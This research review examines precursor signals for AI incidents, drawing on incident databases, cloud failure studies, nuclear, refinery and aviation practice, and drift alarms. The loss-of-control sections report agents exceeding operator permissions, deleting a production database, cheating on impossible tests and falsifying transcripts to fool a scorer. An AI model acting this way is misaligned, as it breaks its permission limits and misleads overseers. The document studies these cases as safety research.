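Seven well-documented cases are too few to show which signals usually come before AI incidents. A collection of thousands might show this. Three public databases now hold hundreds or thousands of records each, but none has a field for signals that somebody saw, or could have seen, before the incident. Studies of failures inside a single company or system give better figures on who notices a failure first.

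### How three databases collect records

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. Incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton (2026), one of the editors.

The OECD's monitor relies much more on automation. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then lists the events that fit the OECD's definitions of an AI incident or hazard. It held about 18,935 of these events in November 2026, according to the OECD, almost twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database had numbered by July. Neither total is a reliable count of AI incidents worldwide, because each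 depends heavily on how the events are collected.

The Agent Incident Registry is smaller and covers only agents and similar systems. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record must have a source that the curators have retrieved and a sentence quoted from it. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

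| Database | Latest size found | Main contents | Closest thing to a signal before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,618 incident numbers (July 2026) | Harm, date and linked reports | Optional labels for known or possible causes |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | Harm, severity, people affected and place | Hazards, as separate records |
| Agent Incident Registry | 487 records (September 2026) | Who acted, what triggered the event, how autonomous the system was, whether harm occurred | Whether a safeguard existed and held |

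None of the entries in the last column is a good substitute. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's sets of labels to the whole database. A hazard in the OECD's monitor might be an early sign of a later incident, but a researcher would have to work out which incident, if any, followed it. The registry has a field for safeguards, but for 390 of the 487 records the sources contain no information about them.

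OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is a typical entry. Its AI-written summary describes how a coding agent misinterpreted a routine task and erased a rental-software company's data, causing a 30-hour outage. The entry also explains that the event counts as an incident because reservations and customer records were lost. The summary doesn't mention anything that someone could have noticed beforehand.

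The AI Incident Database measures reporting lag, the time between an incident and the first published report of it. This helps readers judge how current the records are, but it does not measure lead time.

Most of the evidence is private, so adding a field for early signals to these databases would not be enough. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that contributions to the databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning. They recommend that developers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. OpenAI could date its agents' first messages on the package server only because it had such logs.

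Near misses are scarce in the public record too. The registry has 92 records of agents and other systems failing without an attacker, and 87 of them involved real harm. Such failures probably cause harm much less often than that, and most near misses, such as when somebody stops an agent just before it deletes a database, probably go unreported.

### News reports compared with mandatory crash reports

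Self-driving cars are a rare case where a news-based database can be checked against official records. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues studied the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from July 2014 to February 2025, which had an average reporting delay of 170 days. They compared the incidents from the later years with California's collision reports.

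They gave each month a label, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on the number of incidents and whether it was rising. They did this separately for the news-based records and California's, then checked how often the two labels agreed. They did not try to match individual crashes.

Some agreement happens by luck. If two forecasters each call 90% of days dry, choosing the days at random, they will still agree on 82% of days. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

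kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two sets of labels agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance, so kappa was 0.056 / 0.903, or 0.062. That is 13 matching months out of 85, when luck alone would have produced about eight. (The paper gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, and does not explain the difference.)

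Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of the 85 months in which the news-based database had no incidents. California recorded at least one collision every month, so the labels could not match in those 46. In the other 39 months, they matched a third of the time. Even in those months, the most common news-based label was spread almost evenly across California's labels, so it gave hardly any information about them.

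The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction never raised it above 0.20, so a delay within that range does not explain the mismatch.

The news-based records can be accurate even though kappa is low. They include incidents outside California and some involving Tesla cars under human supervision. Journalists also report pedestrian deaths but rarely dented bumpers, so the database may cover severe crashes better than it covers all collisions, though the comparison did not test this.

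### Forecasting from news-based records

Someone with only the news-based labels could not have told whether California's collisions were rising or falling, or predicted how many would happen the next month. The result covers one technology in one state. But journalists give self-driving cars unusual attention, so records of less visible systems, such as software that screens benefit claims, could easily be worse.

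If many incidents take months to reach the database, the latest months always look quieter than they were, and a forecaster who fits a trend to them will wrongly predict a decline. Analysts can correct for this by estimating how many reports are still to come, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well they estimate the delay. The delay varies widely by subject, and for deepfakes since 2021 the median was one day.

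The editors' work also affects the counts. Atherton notes that the 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026 include older events that editors went back to collect, including a cluster from Kosovo and several incidents with self-driving cars. Training a model on entry dates would therefore introduce a surge that reflects when editors added the incidents, not when they occurred.

A single record can also cover one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching records for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, nearly all from a few records that summarised statements about large groups of users. The number of records therefore rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the number of cases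 rose more than 5,000-fold.

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can still learn from such records. Without using the state's data, they read the self-driving reports one by one and identified the arrival of the company Cruise in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. Their argument is plausible, since an expert can recognise a new fleet of cars as a reason to expect more crashes. But the example is weak evidence that experts can foresee such changes, because the researchers already knew what had happened.

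### Who notices failures in Microsoft's AI services

Companies' internal records avoid many of these problems, because engineers log failures that never reach the news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of reports about Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number about its other cloud services. The 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite comes from this study.

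| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported first | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Monitors raised more false alarms for generative AI than people (including engineers and customers) did, and also missed more incidents. For other services, monitors raised slightly fewer false alarms than people did.

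The "false alarm rate" in this study is the share of alarms that turned out to be false, not the share of quiet periods in which an alarm sounded. The generative AI monitors therefore had a precision of 89%, which is 100% minus their false alarm rate. This is much higher than the 7% in the invented example at the start, partly because their task was easier. For example, one monitor used outcome monitoring, which requires no prediction, and raised an alarm when more than 4% of requests had failed over the past hour.

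The 89% may also overstate the monitors' accuracy. Among the severe generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 19.7% ended without anyone fixing them. The study counts these as real incidents, but an on-call engineer might have called some of them false alarms.

People had to report so many of the failures for several reasons. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from ones designed for other kinds of software. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. Some failures produced no error. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service responded on time but gave a bad answer or had a malfunctioning content filter. Users often found these problems first, as they did with Claude.

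*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 severe incidents between April and June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models for customers. Automatic checks detected 115 of them, or about 74%, before customers reported them.

In the earlier study, monitors had reported 61.7% of the generative AI incidents, so it is tempting to conclude that monitoring improved. The comparison does not support that, for three reasons:

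- The earlier study includes failures of every severity, most of them minor, while the later one includes only severe failures. Suppose monitors always catch 75% of severe failures and 60% of minor ones. The first study would then find a little over 60% and the second 75%, without any improvement.
- The studies cover different services. All 156 incidents in the later one came with an error code, which software can easily detect, whereas a bad answer has none.
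- They define detection differently. The earlier study asks whether a person or a monitor made the report. In the later one, an alert counts as automatic detection if it came before a customer's report, so it could count even if an engineer had already noticed the problem.

Monitors missed 41 severe failures even though all of them produced error codes. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute some delays to low-traffic services, where a few failed requests are not enough to cross an alarm threshold.

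Neither study examines how often a signal appeared before a failure began. The closest evidence is response time. In April 2025, three-quarters of requests on the platform received the first piece of an answer within 0.21 seconds, and in May and June that threshold rose to 0.27 seconds. Ranganathan and colleagues suggest that the servers were nearing their limits. Many of the severe failures involved timeouts or a lack of computing resources, so rising response time is a plausible leading indicator, but three monthly figures cannot show whether it rises before failures or along with them.

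### Failures that set off no alarm

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures that automatic monitoring missed in a personal assistant that Wu runs. The assistant is built from AI agents and has about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its setup. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, it had 22 failures during which every automatic indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

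About 70% of the failures Wu studied were found because a person read the assistant's output and thought something was wrong. This figure can't be applied to failures in general, because Wu included only those that had set off no alarm. The study can show how a failure stays hidden in a system with thousands of checks.

In one case, a fault in the text of a stored note caused a request to fail, and the error message ended up in a file meant to hold news for the language model. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent out as a routine digest. There was no such crisis, and the real intrusion came later. A monitor that only checked whether the digest had arrived would have recorded a success.

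In the 60-day failure, the computer's security settings were blocking a backup. The same settings blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu now records "nothing found" and "not allowed to look" as separate results.

Signals often existed. In one case, a component logged that it had switched to a fallback mode, and nobody read the line for five days. Wu counted at least 28 occasions on which an error left a trace that never reached a person in a usable form.

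Wu also reviewed 15 of the failures to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given a partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem, which was also Cloudflare's difficulty with its feature file. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. These are one operator's judgments of one system, made with help from the AI model that had co-written its code, so the exact figures matter less than the difference between two and 13.

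### Loss of control and impossible tasks

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 published incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents went beyond what their operators had allowed. The Hugging Face intrusion is one of them. Only one of the 22, the deletion of a production database in July 2025, happened in ordinary use. The others came from evaluations, training and internal tests, so they may not be typical of agents in production.

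In six of the 22, the agent could not have completed its task within the rules. In one of these, the target the agent was supposed to attack had expired. In another three, the agent could have succeeded legitimately. In nine, the published reports do not make clear whether it could.

An impossible task may be a useful leading indicator, as OpenAI's message-board data also suggested. But Bouke selected incidents by their outcome, so the six cases cannot show how often an impossible task leads to an incident. Agents must run into missing files and broken links constantly, and presumably most give up or report the problem.

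Controlled experiments can fill part of this gap, because they also record the runs in which nothing went wrong. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one group of these tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could flag the task for a human. So an impossible task was a much weaker warning sign of cheating when the agent had an acceptable way to stop.

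Some agents try to abandon their tasks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so with a command that failed because of a configuration error, then tried seven more times. A monitor could easily count such attempts, and eight of them are reason enough for someone to look at what the agent is doing, even if it has done nothing wrong.

The reports rarely contain this kind of detail. Thirteen of the 22 state that the agent carried on, and five don't mention whether it tried to stop. The reports also omit how many forbidden actions the agent attempted before one succeeded and how many the safeguards blocked. Blocked attempts are the natural events to count as near misses for an agent, and counting them would show whether it was attempting forbidden actions more often. Bouke also reviewed 102 evaluations of agent safety, where blocked attempts should be easy to record, but only 11 scored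 them separately from successful ones.

### Which laws cover near misses

The main laws on AI incidents mostly require companies to report harm that has already happened.

| Rule | What companies must report | Does it cover near misses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | No |
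| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | Only the deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same events as SB 53 | Only the deception |
| California's collision rule for self-driving tests | Collisions | Only if the vehicle hits something |

The EU gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days for other cases. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's lawmakers considered a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, before adopting California's definition.

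The Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified for a report under SB 53, since it caused no death or injury. The law's exception for deceiving a developer to subvert monitoring is narrow and excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Whether the intrusion met that exception could depend on whether agents that falsified their transcripts to fool an automated scorer were subverting OpenAI's monitoring. An agent that a safeguard stops from leaving a test environment would not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer in this way.

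Rules for vehicles are broader in that they cover minor collisions that hurt nobody. A 2021 NHTSA order also required crash reports. These would have included Waymo's collisions with gates and chains, but not its cars driving past stopped school buses.

Even when companies file reports, outside researchers may learn little from them. Mengesha and colleagues found that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires officials to publish the reports, and that the EU does not require its authorities to combine or publish those they receive. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They also note that a developer that releases a model for download cannot see what goes wrong on other people's computers, so they want reporting duties to also cover the businesses that deploy models.

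A voluntary scheme might collect more. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would disclose certain mishaps with agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. If those mishaps include blocked attempts and companies also report how many runs had none, researchers could begin to calculate how often such attempts lead to harm.

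## What nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation learned from precursors

U.S. nuclear plants must report many equipment failures and emergency shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), even when nobody was hurt. NRC analysts then estimate how close the more worrying ones came to damaging a reactor core. Refineries and airlines also track small failures, although managers at one Texas refinery paid most attention to the wrong ones.

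### How the NRC puts a number on a near miss

In 1978, a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to learn more from plants' operating records. An inquiry gave similar advice after a reactor core was badly damaged at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to these recommendations.

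Analysts work from a risk model of each plant. The model starts with a trigger, such as the loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that the backup generators all fail in one power cut in 500, and that the pumps that need no electricity then fail one time in 50. Both would fail in one power cut in 25,000. Adding up the probabilities of every path that ends in core damage gives the total risk from the trigger.

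Analysts score a real event by changing the model to match it. They set the failure probability to 1 for anything that failed and generally leave it unchanged for safeguards that worked, because those might have failed on another day. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event would damage the core. If equipment was broken but nothing triggered an emergency, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted.

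The NRC calls an event a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million. For triggers, the threshold is higher at some plants, so that routine shutdowns don't count. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at one in 1,000 or higher, and the NRC reports significant ones to Congress. As of July 2024, the most recent significant precursor involved damage to the reactor vessel lid and other faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Its figure was about one in 170.

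Most reports from nuclear plants are not classified as precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 plant reports. An initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 turned out to be precursors. Inspectors identified a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported through this system, so even mandatory reporting can miss some.

### A storm in Iowa

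On 10 August 2020, winds of over 100 mph damaged all six sources of outside power at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators ran the safety equipment until outside power returned about 25 hours later. The core was unharmed, but NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) put the chance of core damage from the event at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250.

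| Part of the plant | What happened | What analysts assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power | Lost for about 25 hours | Certain to be lost for at least 12 hours; 0.2% chance that staff would fail to restore it within 24 |
| Filter for one generator's cooling water | Clogged, and staff bypassed it | Certain to clog; 0.1% chance that staff would fail to bypass it |
| Two diesel generators | Both ran | Usual chance of failure |
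| Portable backup equipment | Staff did not need it | Available, but three times as likely to fail as fixed equipment |

In the most dangerous path, both generators and two emergency cooling systems fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. This path accounted for about 35% of the risk.

The same storm debris was reaching the cooling water filters on both generators, so the analysts could not treat the filters as independent. They assumed that about 13% of such blockages would affect both filters. Multiplying two separate failure rates would have given a much lower probability of a double blockage.

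The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range from one in 10,000 to one in 500. Without the portable equipment, the estimated chance of core damage would have been about one in 130. Inspectors found no more than minor violations, and staff had followed the right procedures, so a count of broken rules would have missed one of the decade's most dangerous events.

### Why the number of precursors can mislead

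The NRC identified 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two losses of outside power, including the one at Duane Arnold, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A July 2024 loss of outside power at a plant in South Texas scored only 4 × 10⁻⁶, one two-hundredth of Duane Arnold's figure, yet a simple tally would count the two events equally.

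The scores are hard to check. No precursor in those ten years reached one in 1,000, so the two largest scores add up to less than 0.2%, and all 74 add up to roughly 0.3% at most. Even if the true risk were ten times higher, the chance of no core damage would still have been about 97%, so the absence of an accident is only weak evidence that the scores are accurate. They are more useful for comparing events and deciding what to repair first.

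### Texas City: a good injury rate before an explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling, and a high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed through a stack and formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

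The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that BP had relied on a low injury rate as a sign of safety. In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive. Six days before the 2005 explosion there, the head of the site told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

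Other figures were getting worse. Losses of containment, in which material escapes from a pipe or vessel, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of required safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible said the decline followed a 2003 decision to stop counting this measure towards bonuses.

The unit itself had also shown warning signs. The stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and liquid had risen too high in the tower during most startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated these events. Staff had already reported the faulty gauge, but the restart went ahead.

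In January 2005, consultants described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" after surveying 1,080 employees and interviewing 112. Some workers also feared that managers would punish them for reporting safety problems. The site's leaders accepted the findings, but the explosion came about two months later.

An injury rate mostly reflects common accidents such as slips and falls. These have little to do with whether a tower can overflow, so preventing them could improve the rate without making an explosion less likely. BP also counted a death the same as any other recordable injury in its rate.

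Losses of containment were a better signal, but there were almost 12 a week in 2004, too many to indicate when an explosion would happen. Operators who had seen the tower overfill without consequences may also have concluded that overfilling was safe. But the repeated high levels were a good reason to fix the gauge and investigate the startups.

### Four tiers of indicators

After the explosion, the CSB asked industry and unions to agree on better measures. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts indicators into four tiers. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* says the first two tiers are suitable for nationwide public reporting and the other two are for use inside each plant.

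| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | The explosion |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Some of the smaller leaks |
| 3 | Demands on safeguards, such as exceeding a safe operating limit | Excess liquid in the tower during earlier startups |
| 4 | How well staff and managers carry out safety work | Overdue safety tasks |

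Lower tiers usually give earlier warnings but are less directly linked to severe accidents. For example, an inspection may be overdue on equipment that is in perfect condition. The publicly reported tiers cover releases that have already happened, so a refinery's neighbours may not learn that its towers keep overfilling. But the neighbours can treat a rise in Tier 2 releases as a possible warning of a Tier 1 event.

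### Aviation: pilots' reports and flight data

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

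Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots have less reason to hide mistakes from NASA because it cannot punish them.

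Voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. Suppose pilots report 20 near collisions on runways one year and 40 the next. The number of near collisions may have doubled, or it may have stayed at 200 while the share that pilots reported rose from one in ten to one in five. The second case would be good news, because the airline would be learning about more of its problems.

Flight-data monitoring can measure how often a problem occurs better than pilot reports can, because it doesn't depend on a pilot mentioning the problem. Aircraft record their speed, height and many other values, and airlines use software to find flights that went outside set limits, for example by descending too fast just before landing. If 30 of 10,000 recorded landings broke that limit, the rate is 0.3%.

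Airlines benefit from having both flight recordings and pilots' reports. The recordings rarely show why a crew descended too fast. The pilots might report that a controller had kept them too high for too long, which would suggest a remedy other than more training. Reports can also reveal problems for which nobody has set a limit.

### Heinrich's triangle and its critics

In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing minor accidents would reduce severe ones in proportion.

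Fred Manuele, a safety specialist, challenged Heinrich's ratio in a 2002 book. He pointed out that Heinrich had changed it without explanation in later editions of his book, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Manuele (2017) calls it a myth that reducing the number of accidents reduces severe injuries equally.

Minor injuries can fall while the risk of severe ones stays the same. A hypothetical factory has 290 minor injuries and ten severe ones a year, matching Heinrich's ratio of 29 to 1. Most of the minor injuries are cut hands, while the severe ones are falls from a roof. New gloves prevent 150 cuts, so minor injuries fall by more than half and the ratio drops to 14 to 1, but the roof is as dangerous as before. Something similar may have happened in US construction, where non-fatal injuries have fallen for decades but deaths have proved much harder to reduce.

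The best evidence in Heinrich's favour comes from mining. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health combined official records from 27,446 mining establishments, mostly sand and gravel mines, for 2000 to 2012. They calculated how the probability of a death at a mine varied with its earlier near misses and less severe injuries. Lead author Patrick Yorio explains in ISHN's *The safety triangle* that these events could help predict a later death. However, whether the data formed a triangle depended on how the researchers defined severity.

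The result suggests that mines with more minor events are more dangerous, which is a weaker claim than Heinrich's. It does not establish a fixed ratio or show that the minor and fatal events had the same causes. For example, poor supervision could lead to both cut hands and fatal falls, but gloves would prevent only the cuts.

Because deaths are rare, most mines with many minor injuries would still have no deaths in a given year. The count of minor injuries is therefore better for choosing which mines to inspect first than for deciding which to close.

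As with self-driving cars, a minor event is most informative when it shares a cause with the severe one. At Texas City, the injury rate was the lowest ever while losses of containment rose by 52%. The losses of containment were more relevant to an explosion because they involved the same kind of failure, the escape of hazardous material.

### When precursors are useful

The NRC can score a power cut because engineers have worked out how one could lead to core damage. BP had far more events to study, but it had not investigated how close each overfilled tower came to disaster. Analysts can count small failures, but they have little basis for ranking them unless they know how those failures could lead to a large one.

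They also need to know how often an event could have happened, as with Waymo's school-bus violations. Airlines can divide unsafe landings by all recorded landings, and the NRC can divide precursors by reactor operating time.

Failure rates are most reliable for equipment that stays the same for years. They were less certain for the newer portable equipment at Duane Arnold. Early data suggested that portable generators were three to ten times as likely to fail to start as fixed ones. The analysts multiplied the portable equipment's failure rates by three. Multiplying by ten instead would have raised the estimated chance of core damage by 57%.

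Finally, people must be willing to report what they see. The FAA offers pilots protection in return for reports, whereas some workers at Texas City feared retaliation. Automatic recordings depend less on people's honesty, but people still have to report the problems that no instrument measures.

Several of these conditions are missing for AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of one incident may be divided among a cloud provider, a model developer and the company whose app uses the model, so no single organisation can see them all. There is also no standard way to classify incidents and no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, which makes rates hard to compare.

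*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes a further difficulty with AI agents that store memories. A misleading document saved in one session can change what an agent does in later ones, even if nobody updates the model. Two copies of the same agent can therefore behave differently after a month of use, and one copy's failure rate may be a poor estimate of the other's.

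## Precursor monitoring compared with outcome monitoring in AI

A company can record thousands of measurements of an AI system, but it can let only a few of them trigger alarms that wake an engineer at night. Reliability engineers, who keep online services running, mostly choose measurements that show users are already having trouble. Many safety researchers want earlier alarms. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups have different kinds of harm in mind.

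### The case for waiting for symptoms

An online shop can fail because of a full disk, an expired certificate, a bad update or many other causes. A nearly full disk usually doesn't affect customers. If engineers set an alarm for every cause they could think of, they would get many alarms about harmless conditions and still miss the causes they hadn't thought of. A single alarm on failed purchases covers all of these causes. The guidance for Prometheus, a widely used monitoring tool, therefore recommends using as few alerts as possible and tying them to problems that users experience.

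*Symptom-based alerting for machine learning* (Weichbrodt, 2023) applies this advice to AI, drawing on experience with more than 30 models in production. The talk ranks signals by how close they are to the user. The top priorities are whether predictions turn out to be right and whatever the business most fears, such as unfairly rejecting loan applications. Next is the pattern of the system's answers, such as the share of payments it calls fraudulent. Incoming data usually come last and mainly help engineers find the cause after another alert. Weichbrodt quotes a data scientist at a lending company whose new tool raised several alerts a week about changes in incoming data: "We did not take any action on the alerts."

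Outcomes are not always available in time. Zillow's labels were delayed by several months, and a lender that rejects somebody for suspected fraud may never find out whether it was wrong. In such cases, Weichbrodt recommends monitoring the model's outputs, which can change long before anyone measures a loss.

Weichbrodt's own list of past failures also includes some that a check on incoming data would have caught. In one, a fraud model began receiving times in milliseconds instead of seconds. A fixed rule could reject such values with hardly any false alarms, so the objection to alarms on causes is much weaker for errors that are never harmless.

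### The case for acting earlier

Outcome monitoring works only if somebody notices the harm while it can still be limited. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that many serious failures of AI systems look like ordinary work. For example, an AI-written summary that is plausible but wrong may pass through several people before somebody bases a decision on it. People who have had many good answers also tend to check the next one less carefully, which weakens the human checks that outcome monitoring relies on. The paper is a perspective and has no new data on how often this happens, but some of the failures in Wu's personal assistant, which went unnoticed for weeks, fit the description.

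Agents add a second problem because their mistakes can be actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, that can be impossible to undo, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's mistaken text. Deaths are the clearest example of a harm that nobody should wait to observe.

The engineers' advice developed around services that fail often and recover fully. A website works as well after an outage as it did before, although its owner has lost some sales. Safety researchers worry more about rare events that leave permanent damage, and a rule that suits one kind of harm may suit the other poorly.

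### How much a false alarm can cost

An early alarm pays for itself when

chance of an incident × sensitivity × harm avoided > chance of no incident × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

An alarm is worth using if the damage it prevents in an average week exceeds the cost of its false alarms. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of an incident each week, and the alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If each incident it catches would have done $500,000 of damage, the alarm saves 0.005 × 0.8 × $500,000, or $2,000 a week on average. It also produces 0.995 × 0.05, or about 0.05, false alarms a week. The alarm therefore breaks even when each false alarm costs about $2,000 / 0.05, or $40,000.

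An alarm that leads to an hour of checking is worthwhile because an engineer's hour costs far less than a serious incident. Closing a large online shop for a day in response to an alarm might cost more than the incident itself.

"Harm avoided" should include only the harm that the early alarm prevents and outcome monitoring would not. If engineers would notice the incident quickly without the early alarm and prevent 90% of the damage, the alarm can save at most the remaining $50,000.

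| Change to the invented example | Most a false alarm can cost |
|---|---|
| None | About $40,000 |
| False alarm rate of 1% instead of 5% | About $200,000 |
| Response to the alarm works only half the time | About $20,000 |
| Incidents ten times rarer | About $4,000 |
| Outcome monitoring would prevent 90% of the harm anyway | About $4,000 |
| Incidents ten times rarer, but 100 times as harmful | About $400,000 |

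The last two rows roughly match the two positions. If outcome monitoring is good, an early alarm prevents little additional harm from an ordinary outage. For a rare, irreversible disaster, even an alarm that is nearly always wrong can be worth having.

The formula ignores that repeated false alarms slow people's response to real ones. It also requires putting a price on the harm, which is difficult when people may die. But researchers have begun to measure the false alarm rate.

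### Chest X-rays: changed data and unchanged accuracy

Medical imaging is a good test of precursor monitoring because researchers can compare a drift alarm with the model's accuracy on the same patients. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. The images dated from 2016 to 2020 and included the first wave of COVID-19. A model was used to detect 14 conditions in each image.

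The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model's average AUROC hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived, but a drift detector that compared recent images and predictions with older ones raised an alarm after a delay.

Someone who wanted a warning of falling accuracy would call this a false alarm, because accuracy stayed stable. Kore and colleagues conclude instead that accuracy is a poor way to detect changes in patients. Both readings are reasonable. The 14 conditions used to measure accuracy did not include COVID-19, so a stable score could not show whether the model was useful for the new disease.

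Kore and colleagues point out that drift can also make outcome measurements unreliable. In an invented version of their example, a hospital checks the model's answers for 90 men and ten women every month to match its usual mix of patients. The model is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women, so the hospital measures an error rate of 6.5%. If the mix reverses and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and ten women, it will still measure 6.5%, although the true rate is now 18.5%. With a drift alarm, the hospital would know to update its sample.

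The detector needed many images to work. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase in male patients only when the increase reached 40%, and with 500 it never detected one. A large hospital may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, so its warning could come too late.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (October 2026), Badea, Rotaru and colleagues tested more directly whether drift alarms indicate harm. They altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as by blurring or rotating them, and ran them through two models. One alarm monitored each model's internal representation, the numbers it computes from an image before giving an answer. Another monitored the answers.

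| What the researchers changed | Alarm on internal numbers | Alarm on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% to 7% of tests | 3% to 7% of tests |
| The images, in 30 ways | 97% | 52% |
| Internal numbers, in ways that could not affect any answer | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The last row matters most for estimating false alarms. The first alarm went off at every harmless change in the test. A hospital's data change all the time, often harmlessly, so the false alarm rate in use would depend on how often such changes happen. A vendor who tested this alarm on unchanged data could truthfully advertise a rate of 3% to 7%.

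The models sometimes did better by one measure on the altered images. In 22 of the 60 combinations of model and alteration, the model's probabilities came closer to the true frequencies.

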